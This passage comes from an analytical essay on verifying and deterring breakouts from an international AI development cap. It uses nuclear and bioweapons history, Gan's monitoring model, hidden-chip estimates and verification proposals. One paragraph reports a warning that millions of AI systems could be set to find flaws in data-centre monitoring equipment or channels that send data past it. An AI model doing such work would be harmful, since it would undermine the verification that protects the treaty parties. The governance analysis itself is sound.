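India seems to have preferred both countries testing over continued restraint, so R was greater than C in the earlier condition for compliance. Even a rival certain to respond at once couldn't have deterred India. The same would be true of a party to an AI cap if it feared a country outside the cap.

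A week after the first Indian tests, India's home minister told Pakistan to recognise that the situation in Kashmir had changed. Clinton offered Pakistan aid and fighter aircraft if it held back, but its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, tested anyway. Pakistan's tests meant that India could no longer claim a new advantage, but both countries were now openly above the nuclear threshold and under American sanctions.

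It is less clear whether matching each other made India and Pakistan safer. Sumit Ganguly and S. Paul Kapur, who disagree about much of this history, both think nuclear weapons make a deliberate large-scale war between the two countries unlikely, according to *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, New Paradigms Forum's review of their joint book. But in 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into the Indian-held heights above Kargil, and the two countries fought a limited war within about a year of their nuclear tests.

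Pakistan could respond in 17 days because it had already done nearly all the work. The equivalent in AI would be a party that had secretly trained a forbidden model, or come very close, and needed only to switch it on. A party that still had to train one would take much longer.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Pakistan could match India's tests because it heard about them the same day. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, shows what happens when a violation stays hidden. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It allowed work on vaccines and other peaceful research and provided for no inspectors, so any country with a good pharmaceutical industry remained latent.

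The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, greatly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

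The first strong public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but couldn't prove it, and some independent scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The first detailed insider account came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Other governments therefore had no strong grounds for suspicion until four years after the convention took effect, and no reliable account until more than fourteen years after.

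With delays this long, a rival's ability to restart within a month hardly matters. But slow detection was only one reason the United States didn't match the Soviet programme. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and thought germ weapons had little military use. When it began to suspect Soviet cheating in 1980, it did not restart. The Soviet Union therefore had little reason to fear a matching programme, even if it was caught.

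The Soviet Union also gained little from its long head start. Its germ weapons gave it no obvious leverage over a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, and the Soviet state collapsed while the programme was still running. A fourteen-year lead from a secret AI programme would be much more useful, and perhaps even a lead of a few months would be.

The Soviet scientists also misjudged the Americans. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the former American weapons sites and found that they had been unable to make weapons for years. An earlier visit probably would not have ended the Soviet programme, which had powerful backers, but it would have removed one of the reasons its staff gave themselves for working on it.

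Biopreparat is a good model for the research part of an AI breakout. A few dozen people looking for a better algorithm in a legitimate laboratory would be no easier to spot than people growing anthrax in a vaccine plant. Biopreparat is a poorer model for a large training run, which needs far more chips and electricity than any germ laboratory.

### Iran

Iran's main opponents did not need to match its nuclear capability. The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads, and most observers think Israel has had nuclear weapons since about 1967. Iran had only the means to make a weapon, so the latency was one-sided, and officials publicly discussed how quickly Iran could use those means. The figures below are American estimates of how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

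| Date | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | 2 to 3 months | Obama administration |
| Under the deal | At least a year | Obama administration |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, Pentagon official |
| May 2025 | Probably under a week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

Iran would have needed months more, perhaps over a year, to turn the uranium into a weapon it could deliver. A breakout time therefore depends heavily on which threshold one chooses. Estimates for AI would differ in the same way if one official counted the time to finish a training run and another counted the time to build something dangerous with the model.

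The 2015 Iran nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the 90 percent that weapons usually need, and cut Iran's stockpile and its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By limiting latency itself, as Perkovich and Acton recommend, it gave other countries most of a year to notice a breakout and react. It failed because President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The next year Iran began to exceed the limits, eventually enriching to 60 percent.

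Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel claimed Iran was preparing to build one. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025).

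The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years. But Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and later let them into only the undamaged sites. Talks in Geneva ended without a deal on 26 February 2026. The next day, the IAEA reported that it could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February, and nuclear sites came under attack once more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

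The heaviest fighting ended in April 2026 without agreed limits on Iran's nuclear work. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. On 13 November the agency reported that it still couldn't locate either the 440 kilograms or the more than eight tonnes of uranium enriched to lower levels. Iran now argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The attackers destroyed a lot of equipment, but they know less about where the uranium is than they did before the first strike.

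Iranian leaders had hoped for the opposite result. Fuhrmann quotes the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as saying that Iran's neighbours would draw "the proper conclusion" once Iran had mastered nuclear fuel production. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* also predicted that working enrichment plants would discourage attacks, because a country with such plants usually has many sites, some of them buried, and bombing them might spread radioactive material. Israel and the United States bombed them anyway. The theory can account for this, because it also predicts that a country that seems to be racing for a bomb will invite attack, and Israel's government thought Iran was doing so.

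A country under attack may also run out of time to use its latency. Iraq began a crash programme after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait by the end of that February.

Iran's position is much closer to that of a smaller country facing the coalition proposed by MIRI's Technical Governance Team than to that of the United States or China under an AI cap. The United States and China could each restart their own development, and each has nuclear weapons to discourage an attack. A smaller country might have enough chips to alarm the great powers but too few to deter them. After the first attack, it might decide that inspectors were helping to choose the next targets, as Iran has accused the IAEA of doing.

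### Statistical studies of nuclear latency

A few cases chosen because they are well known can't show what usually happens to latent countries, so *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists every plant built between 1939 and 2012 that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It counts 241 plants in 31 countries. Only ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

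They then tested whether latent countries got into fewer military disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They paired each possible attacker with each possible target for every year from 1945 to 2000, and counted a target as latent if it had at least one working plant but no bomb. They used probit regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no event while holding other measured factors constant.

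Latent countries were nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute, even after accounting for active weapons programmes. In the first model, they were also 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result disappeared once the model included weapons programmes. These percentages are changes to small risks. If a pair of countries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dispute in a given year, a 40 percent reduction would make it 0.6 in 1,000.

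Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that latency invited coercion without deterring anyone, using several measures of latency and a range of military and bargaining outcomes. They predicted that latency would probably do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal. Events since 2025 fit that prediction, although by then the deal had collapsed and Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps also found older evidence of the danger, counting 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

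In a 2024 book, Fuhrmann tries to explain both results by separating restrained programmes from unrestrained ones, in which a country is racing for a bomb. The book uses a longer list of about 250 plants in 33 countries. One test measures how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pairs where one rival became latent with the change in similar pairs where neither did.

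When the new latent power was restrained, the rivals' foreign policy preferences became 8 to 12 percent more alike, an effect that lasted at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 percent less alike. Voting at the UN is very different from going to war, but a later chapter, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), applied the same general approach to fatal disputes and international crises. Restrained latent powers had fewer crises and were better able to deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. Unrestrained ones deterred less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack and arms races.

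Countries don't become latent at random, and all of this work has to account for that. Rich, well-protected countries such as Japan and the Netherlands can afford enrichment plants and might have had few disputes even without them. Suppose a country with some unmeasured advantage has a 0.5 percent chance of a dispute each year and a country without it has a 1 percent chance. If 80 percent of latent countries have the advantage but only 20 percent of the others do, the average risk is 0.6 percent for latent countries and 0.9 percent for the others. Latent countries would then appear a third safer even if latency had no effect.

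The bias can also run the other way, because countries often seek latency when they already feel threatened, which would make latency look more dangerous than it is. Secrecy is another problem. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and a plant that no rival knows about can't deter anyone. Fuhrmann compares changes over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between countries. That doesn't help much if a country builds a plant just as its relations with a rival are getting better or worse for some other reason.

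Fuhrmann coded programmes as restrained or unrestrained according to what the latent country was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals think it is doing, and officials in one government may disagree about that. He regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies partly for this reason. A researcher who knows that a country later built a bomb may also be quicker to see signs of a race in its earlier behaviour.

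The most relevant result for an AI cap is that restrained latent powers deterred their rivals from arming. Most of the other tests measure whether latency protects a country from attack or wins it influence, and Fuhrmann and Tkach's model doesn't separately estimate what happens when both countries in a pair are latent. But deterring a rival from arming depends on the rival believing that the latent country will hold back if the rival does, and that it could respond if the rival armed. In 1961 President Nasser declared that Egypt would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel built them anyway, and Egypt, which had no plants that could make useful amounts of bomb material, never did.

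## Dispute over detection: can a breakout be seen and answered in time?

To deter a breakout, a party to an AI cap has to be able to restart and has to learn of the breakout early enough for a restart to help. Egypt couldn't have matched Israel's bomb, and the United States, which could have matched the Soviet germ weapons programme, learned of it very late.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan describes a 1989 American government paper on how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation. The paper distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan then works out how much monitoring an AI pause would need to leave time for countermeasures.

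### The price of deterrence

In Gan's example, two countries pause AI development for 36 months. One is six months behind and may secretly carry on. The leader stays paused until it finds out, and it loses its strategic position if the follower overtakes it first. The response window is therefore the time the follower needs to catch up. Let w be the time left in that window for detection after subtracting the time the leader needs to restart.

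Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month. If m is 0.05, the chance of a finding is about 5 percent each month. The chance that w months pass without one is e^(−mw), so the chance of catching a breakout in time is

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

With m at 0.05, the chance of detection is 26 percent over six months, 45 percent over a year and 95 percent over five years. Monitoring that is very likely to uncover a five-year programme would therefore miss most programmes that last a year or less.

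Under the condition given earlier, compliance pays when q is at least (T − C) / (T − R), where T is the value of an unanswered breakout, C of mutual restraint and R of an open race. Putting Gan's formula for q into that condition and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

With Gan's values of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032. At that rate a finding takes 31 months on average, and the leader catches a 12-month breakout about 32 percent of the time.

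The parties also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the example, in the same units as the payoffs. A country will sign only if the cap, after that cost, is worth at least as much as the race:

m ≤ (C − R) / 27

Restraint is worth 1.5 more than the race, so neither country will accept more than 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months. That much monitoring deters a breakout only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

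### Why the window shrinks

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap narrows. However, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Best chance of a timely finding that both would pay for |
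|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 27% |

The last column applies Gan's formula to a detection rate of 0.0556 per month, the highest either country would accept. Deterrence needs about a 32 percent chance of detecting a breakout before the follower could catch up. At this rate, the chance falls below that level once the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. After that, no monitoring that both countries would accept is enough.

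If monitoring cost half as much, the cap could last until month 31.8. By then so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.79 months. The countries have only 12 months even on the first day, so the cap couldn't start.

An inspection rule that is strict enough at first may become too lax. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breakout would find it with two months to spare at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late if it began in month 12. The parties could agree to tighten inspections over time or to restart sooner. They could also stop installing chips, as Davidson proposes, since the window in Gan's model shrinks only because compute grows.

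How long the cap lasts depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the cap would last only until month 10.9. But Plan A projects much slower growth during its five-year pause. Forethought quotes figures from the plan's supplement in which compute grows 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. The window would shrink more slowly at Plan A's rate, but it would have to stay open for much longer.

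### A deterred breakout can still succeed

If the parties do only enough monitoring to deter a breakout, one attempted anyway still succeeds about 68 percent of the time, so they may want to monitor more than that.

Cutting the success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19, findings a month. At Gan's price, that rate would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the cap. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 before both countries would pay for the monitoring.

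Each month the leader needs to restart leaves one month less for detection. The cap lasts until month 14.8 if a restart takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. The locked chips in Aarne and Petrie's proposal would be a serious problem. If the honest party needed six months to free its chips, only six months would remain for detection on the cap's first day, which is already less than the critical window.

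Shared safety research, by contrast, makes the cap more stable. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify that too, the risk of catastrophe falls by 32 percent in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause. Applying this reduction to the 10 percent risk that Gan assigns to mutual restraint lowers that risk to 6.8 percent and raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the cap lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

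These inputs, like the payoffs, are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project and simply chose the cost of monitoring. The dates are useful for comparing arrangements, but they don't predict how long a treaty would last. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic loss, although the follower in this example doesn't stay ahead. The leader restarts at month 36 and still finishes first, even if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds.

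The model also leaves out false alarms, because every finding in it is true and public. In practice, inspectors could produce findings faster by accepting weaker evidence, but more of those findings would be wrong. Gan's results assume the leader would really restart, and they allow less time when the two countries are more alike.

### Watching declared chips

Large groups of chips are probably the easiest part of AI development to watch, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed treaty, would look for these groups using sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

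In Gan's model, the rates of independent sources add up, so several weak methods can make up a stronger one. Three sources that each produced a finding once in five years would together produce 0.05 findings a month, enough to deter a breakout until about month 16. Real sources would be less independent, since a government that falsifies its power records will probably also threaten its engineers.

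Finding the chips doesn't show how they are being used. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use.

Other engineers are working on recomputation. Devices record the data that enters and leaves each rack of chips, and a computer that the inspectors trust reruns a random sample of jobs to see whether it gets the same results. If it reruns one job in a thousand, a single forbidden job would almost always go undetected, but a party that ran 5,000 of them would go undetected less than 1 percent of the time. This works only if the party can neither predict which jobs the inspectors will choose nor send data around the recorders.

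Inspectors can rerun a declared program to confirm that it produced a given result, but they still have to decide whether the program is allowed. This has become harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and scoring the results, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A violator could generate the attempts on declared chips and use them to train a model on hidden chips. Inspectors would therefore need to limit what leaves a data centre as well as check what happens inside it.

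*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. It estimates that verifying rules on AI development and use in data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would put purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and run computations on secret data in a separate data centre that each party had checked. The report predicts that some other AI activities will be harder to verify.

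A year later, Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A estimated that the monitoring technology was one to two years away. Both estimates are measured from when the work is funded.

Engineers have begun testing parts of it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the firm's pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells engineering in this field and has an interest in its growth, but an open attempt to break the equipment is the right kind of test. Monitoring a data centre with a hundred thousand chips, owned by a government that wants to cheat, would be much harder than monitoring a few racks.

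In his Forethought critique of Plan A, Davidson warns that a violating government could tamper with the monitoring equipment or find unexpected channels for sending data past it. By the mid-2030s, the government might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for such flaws. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse this kind of work, but concedes that the people who maintain the equipment would have to look for the same flaws to fix them.

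### Hidden chips

A party could also avoid the inspectors by keeping some chips out of the declared data centres. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, quotes Plan A's supplement as estimating, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten gives a figure just above that range, with the two governments failing to trace 1.5 percent of existing chips.

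The supplement's range assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. The range also covers only what China could obtain without leaving "unambiguous evidence". American officials might still have strong suspicions, which again raises the question of how much suspicion a cap can survive.

Even a small share of the world's chips is a large number. A commenter on the post gives the authors' median estimate as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 700 watts each, these would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though newer chips would need less power for the same work. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the 1.5 million H100s could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in under three weeks. A cap set at that size would offer little protection against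 such a project.

The breakout that Plan A is meant to stop should take much longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to have an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive lead. It predicts that progress will depend mainly on compute, and the declared projects would have roughly a hundred times as much as the hidden one.

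If they are right, even weak monitoring has time to work. At 0.032 findings a month, monitoring in Gan's model catches only 32 percent of breakouts that take a year, but 98 percent of those that take ten. If the hidden project needed just two years, the figure would be a little over half. Gan's 12-month breakout is quicker because the follower secretly runs its normal national programme, most of which would be in declared data centres, where inspectors have the best view. A government would therefore have to choose between a fast breakout and one that is easier to hide.

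The estimate of more than a decade depends partly on when the deal begins, which in the scenario is about a year before AI can automate programming. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the authors writes that covert projects would be "much more worrying" if the deal started after that point.

It depends even more on how well Plan A holds back algorithmic progress, which could leak to a hidden project. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, as Ho and his colleagues estimate, then after about four and a half years a project with 1 percent of today's compute could do what would now take all of it.

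A commenter on the same post thinks the hidden chips might already be enough. The commenter estimates that one H100 can perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain, so 1.5 million could run that many humanlike minds if somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Nobody has one, and the authors reply that the 1.5 million figure doesn't account for the chance of discovery. They would also like others to improve their estimate, because members of their team disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

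Smugglers evade US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which gives another reason for caution. A working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. If these were all H100s in one data centre, 10,000 would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, and 300,000 would need about ten. A treaty would require China to open its records and let auditors in, so the count should be more accurate. But China could begin the treaty with smuggled chips that don't appear in any record of sales to China.

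### Research leaves fewer traces

A few people using permitted chips can find a better algorithm. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval. At the earlier rate, 16 H100s, the largest group allowed outside monitored sites, could finish a run of that size in about 18 days. A small team could test around 20 ideas a year without an inspector seeing its chips. It wouldn't know whether the best ones worked at a much larger scale, but it would have a short list to try in a breakout.

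To enforce their ban on such research, Scher and colleagues rely on measures such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. These might work well in a large project, where any one of several hundred people could talk. They would be weaker against a dozen loyal employees, especially in a country where speaking to foreign inspectors is dangerous.

Plan A's requirement to publish research would let inspectors compare what a company published with what it was running. But a company could keep its best idea secret, and a government planning a breakout would have a strong reason to encourage that secrecy.

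Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. In one possible outcome described by Astral Codex Ten, someone could train a dangerous system on the computers of an ordinary university department. Any country could then hide the computers it needed, and two governments that distrusted each other could no longer verify a deal.

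### Monitoring without inspectors

Governments that threaten to sabotage one another's projects under MAIM have the same problems, and they lack an agreement that lets inspectors in. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this could make the threat dangerous to everyone, because a state could miss a real breakthrough and act too late, or mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough and attack for no reason.

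The article's first objection is that states would rely too much on chips and data centres to judge each other's progress. In its hypothetical example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China is about to pull ahead. States could just as easily underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers attributed this partly to better algorithms, which satellite images cannot show.

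If two rival governments share Abecassis's fear of a breakthrough too fast to answer, and each knows the other does, either may attack on weak evidence. AI development is spread over many companies and sites, and each side misses different parts of the other's work. Chinese spies can exploit lax security at American companies. American spies probably find Chinese laboratories harder to enter, but they can study the models that Chinese companies release openly.

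Spying also gives the other side a reason to hide more. An agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can usually also steal its methods, so a government can't tell whether a rival is spying to detect a breakout or to prepare its own. Governments may also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

Inspectors under a cap could clear up some of these mistakes, for example by visiting the new data centre to see whether it was serving customers. They would help much less with a surprise like R1, because they might inspect every chip involved and still not understand how much a new algorithm had improved the model.

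Governments would want their own sources in any case, since they are more likely to act on evidence they collected themselves. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help. It also recommends stronger controls on chip exports.

### When transparency is itself a danger

Besides the money and effort involved, states have another reason to refuse inspections. Gan cites *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the transparency needed to verify compliance can threaten a state's security. Inspections thorough enough to show that a country isn't cheating may also give its rivals enough information to attack it. The country may then prefer an arms race to an agreement that both sides would otherwise have kept.

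Gan leaves this loss of security out of the model. If opening its data centres reduced each country's security by 0.5, a third of what it gains from restraint, each would have only 1.0 left to spend on monitoring. The critical window would rise to 10.3 months, and the cap would last a little under six months instead of almost nineteen. If the loss grew with the amount of monitoring, it would have the same effect as a higher price for monitoring, and doubling that price is enough to prevent the agreement altogether.

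AI inspectors might see sensitive information, such as a developer's algorithms, its customers' conversations or military work that the cap allows. They might also copy a model, which would give the other side a finished product. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for methods that are "trusted, visible, and confidential", but it is difficult to achieve all three at once.

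Cryptography may help. An article on Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. A developer might use them to prove that a training run stayed below the limit while keeping the model secret. The Oxford report's jointly checked data centre would serve a similar purpose, but both parties would have to trust the equipment, and each would worry that the other had built something into it.

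These techniques protect what is inside the computers, but not the data centre's location, power lines and cooling, which a saboteur would want to know. A country loses little by showing inspectors its buildings if the other parties would respond to a breakout only by restarting their own programmes. But if they would bomb or sabotage the data centres, every visit helps them choose targets, so a threat meant to enforce the cap may make the cap harder to verify.

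## Dispute over equality: do similar endowments steady the cap?

Detecting a breakout in time helps a party only if it can catch up, so defenders of mutual latency usually want the parties to be roughly equal. Between equals, a violator's head start is only as long as its rival's response time. Argentina and Brazil, which both chose not to build a bomb, were nearly equal in nuclear technology. But in Gan's model of an AI pause, a cap fails sooner when the two countries are more alike.

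Part of the disagreement is about what equality means, because two parties can be equal in some of these respects and unequal in others:

- Capability: how good each party's AI is when the cap begins, and so how far it still has to go to the threshold
- Compute: how fast each party could cover that distance
- Speed of restart: how soon each could resume development after detecting a breakout
- Stakes: how much each expects to gain or lose from the cap and from a race

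Breakout time depends largely on model capability and compute, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A party with weaker models but more chips may reach the threshold as soon as its rival does.

A party's restart speed affects only how quickly it can respond to the other's breakout. Suppose two parties have equal breakout times and each detects a breakout after two months. One can restart by government order within a month, while the other needs four months because its legislature has to vote. The slow restarter would get a three-month head start by cheating, while the fast one would get six months. The party with the slower procedure therefore gives its rival more reason to cheat.

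### Less time between similar rivals

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it relies mostly on copying and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Gan then speeds up the follower's own research and slows its copying, while keeping the six-month lag. The cap can hold only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months, the critical window.

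| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Time to catch up at the start of the cap | Last month in which the cap can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 months | never |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months | never |

In the last two rows the follower copies nothing, and its catch-up time is:

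catch-up time = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

L is the follower's lag in months, d is the month in which it starts to cheat, and κ is its research speed relative to the leader's. Growing compute doubles the speed of research every year, so γ, the growth rate of that speed, is about 0.0578 a month. With a six-month lag, equal compute and a breakout on the first day, 1 − e^(−γL) is 0.293, and the follower needs ln(1.293)/0.0578, or about 4.4 months, to catch up. If it broke out a year later, it would need only 2.4 months.

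The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the length of the window, so this follower requires about 2.7 times as much as the one in the main example. Inspectors would have to produce a finding about once a year instead of once every 31 months, but neither country would pay for more than one every 18 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the cap could start, but by the formula above it would last only about five months.

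The formula also shows how large a capability lead is needed to offset a rival's compute. Without copying, a cap can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute. A lead of 7.3 months is enough if the follower has half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months is enough if it has a quarter.

### What counts as a decisive lead

Two countries that pause at the same level have no gap to close, so if one secretly advances, it is ahead at once. If merely being ahead is decisive, the other has no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

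Gan therefore also considers the case where a violator needs to make a certain amount of progress before its lead is decisive. Let Δ be the number of months that this progress would take at full speed from the start of the cap. The window for a breakout that begins in month d is then:

window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

On the first day the window equals Δ, and it shrinks as compute grows. If a six-month lead is decisive, the cap never holds, because six months is already shorter than the critical window. If a decisive lead takes nine months, the cap holds until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. If a violator has to cover the model's whole 18-month path to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, the cap holds until month 22.8.

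These dates depend on the same inputs as Gan's other results. If monitoring cost half as much, a cap between equals could last until about month 11 even if a six-month lead were decisive. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that newly sold computing power was doubling every nine months. With that doubling time, the formula gives about month 17 instead of month 12.4.

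Equality shortens the head start, as its defenders say, but it also removes the buffer that a lead provides. A leader has more time to notice a follower's breakout, because the follower must first catch up. The follower has no such protection if the leader cheats, because the leader is already ahead.

If a 12-month lead is decisive, and ignoring the growth of compute, two equal parties each need 12 months of unanswered progress to win. If one party is six months ahead, it needs only six more, while the other needs 18. The cap is only as strong as the shorter of these periods, so equality makes it safer in this case. Inequality helps only if the leader isn't tempted to break the cap, or if its breakout would take a long time to become decisive.

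Gan's main example comes close to assuming that the leader is easy to deter, because it fixes the window for responding to the leader at 12 months throughout the pause. Gan also tries a version in which that window shrinks as compute grows and the leader wins after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress. The cap then fails at month 12.4, the same date as when the parties are fully equal. Much of the apparent benefit of inequality therefore comes from the assumption about deterrence.

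### Unequal stakes

In Gan's model, countries normally expect to share control of the future equally, whether they keep the cap or race each other. A country that expects a smaller share values both the cap and the race less, but a successful breakout would still give it full control. It therefore has more to gain and less to lose by cheating.

With Gan's other values, a follower that expects 40 percent of control gets 2.14 from restraint, 0.76 from a race and 3.2 from an unanswered breakout. Deterring it takes a 43 percent chance of a timely answer, up from 32 percent when the shares are equal. Deterring the leader, which expects 60 percent, takes only a 17 percent chance. The follower also gains less from the cap, so it will pay less for monitoring, and the cap ends in month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. Even with a 55–45 split in the leader's favour, it ends in month 10.8.

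If the two countries differ only in their shares, an equal split makes the cap easiest to keep. But in the main example the follower has the shorter window, and the cap lasts longest if the follower gets a little more than half. If the follower gets 55 percent, the cap holds until month 25.7. A leader that wants the cap to last may therefore have to offer the weaker party better terms than it would win in a race.

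### Buying restraint with technology

A leader could offer technology, among other things. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks when a leader can persuade a laggard to hold back by sharing discoveries.

In their model, two states decide in each round whether to do research. Research costs money, may add one step of ordinary AI knowledge, and may cause an accident that harms both. Any new step may produce transformative AI, which ends the contest and rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands the laggard one older step, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing, unless the gap is wide enough that the laggard gives up.

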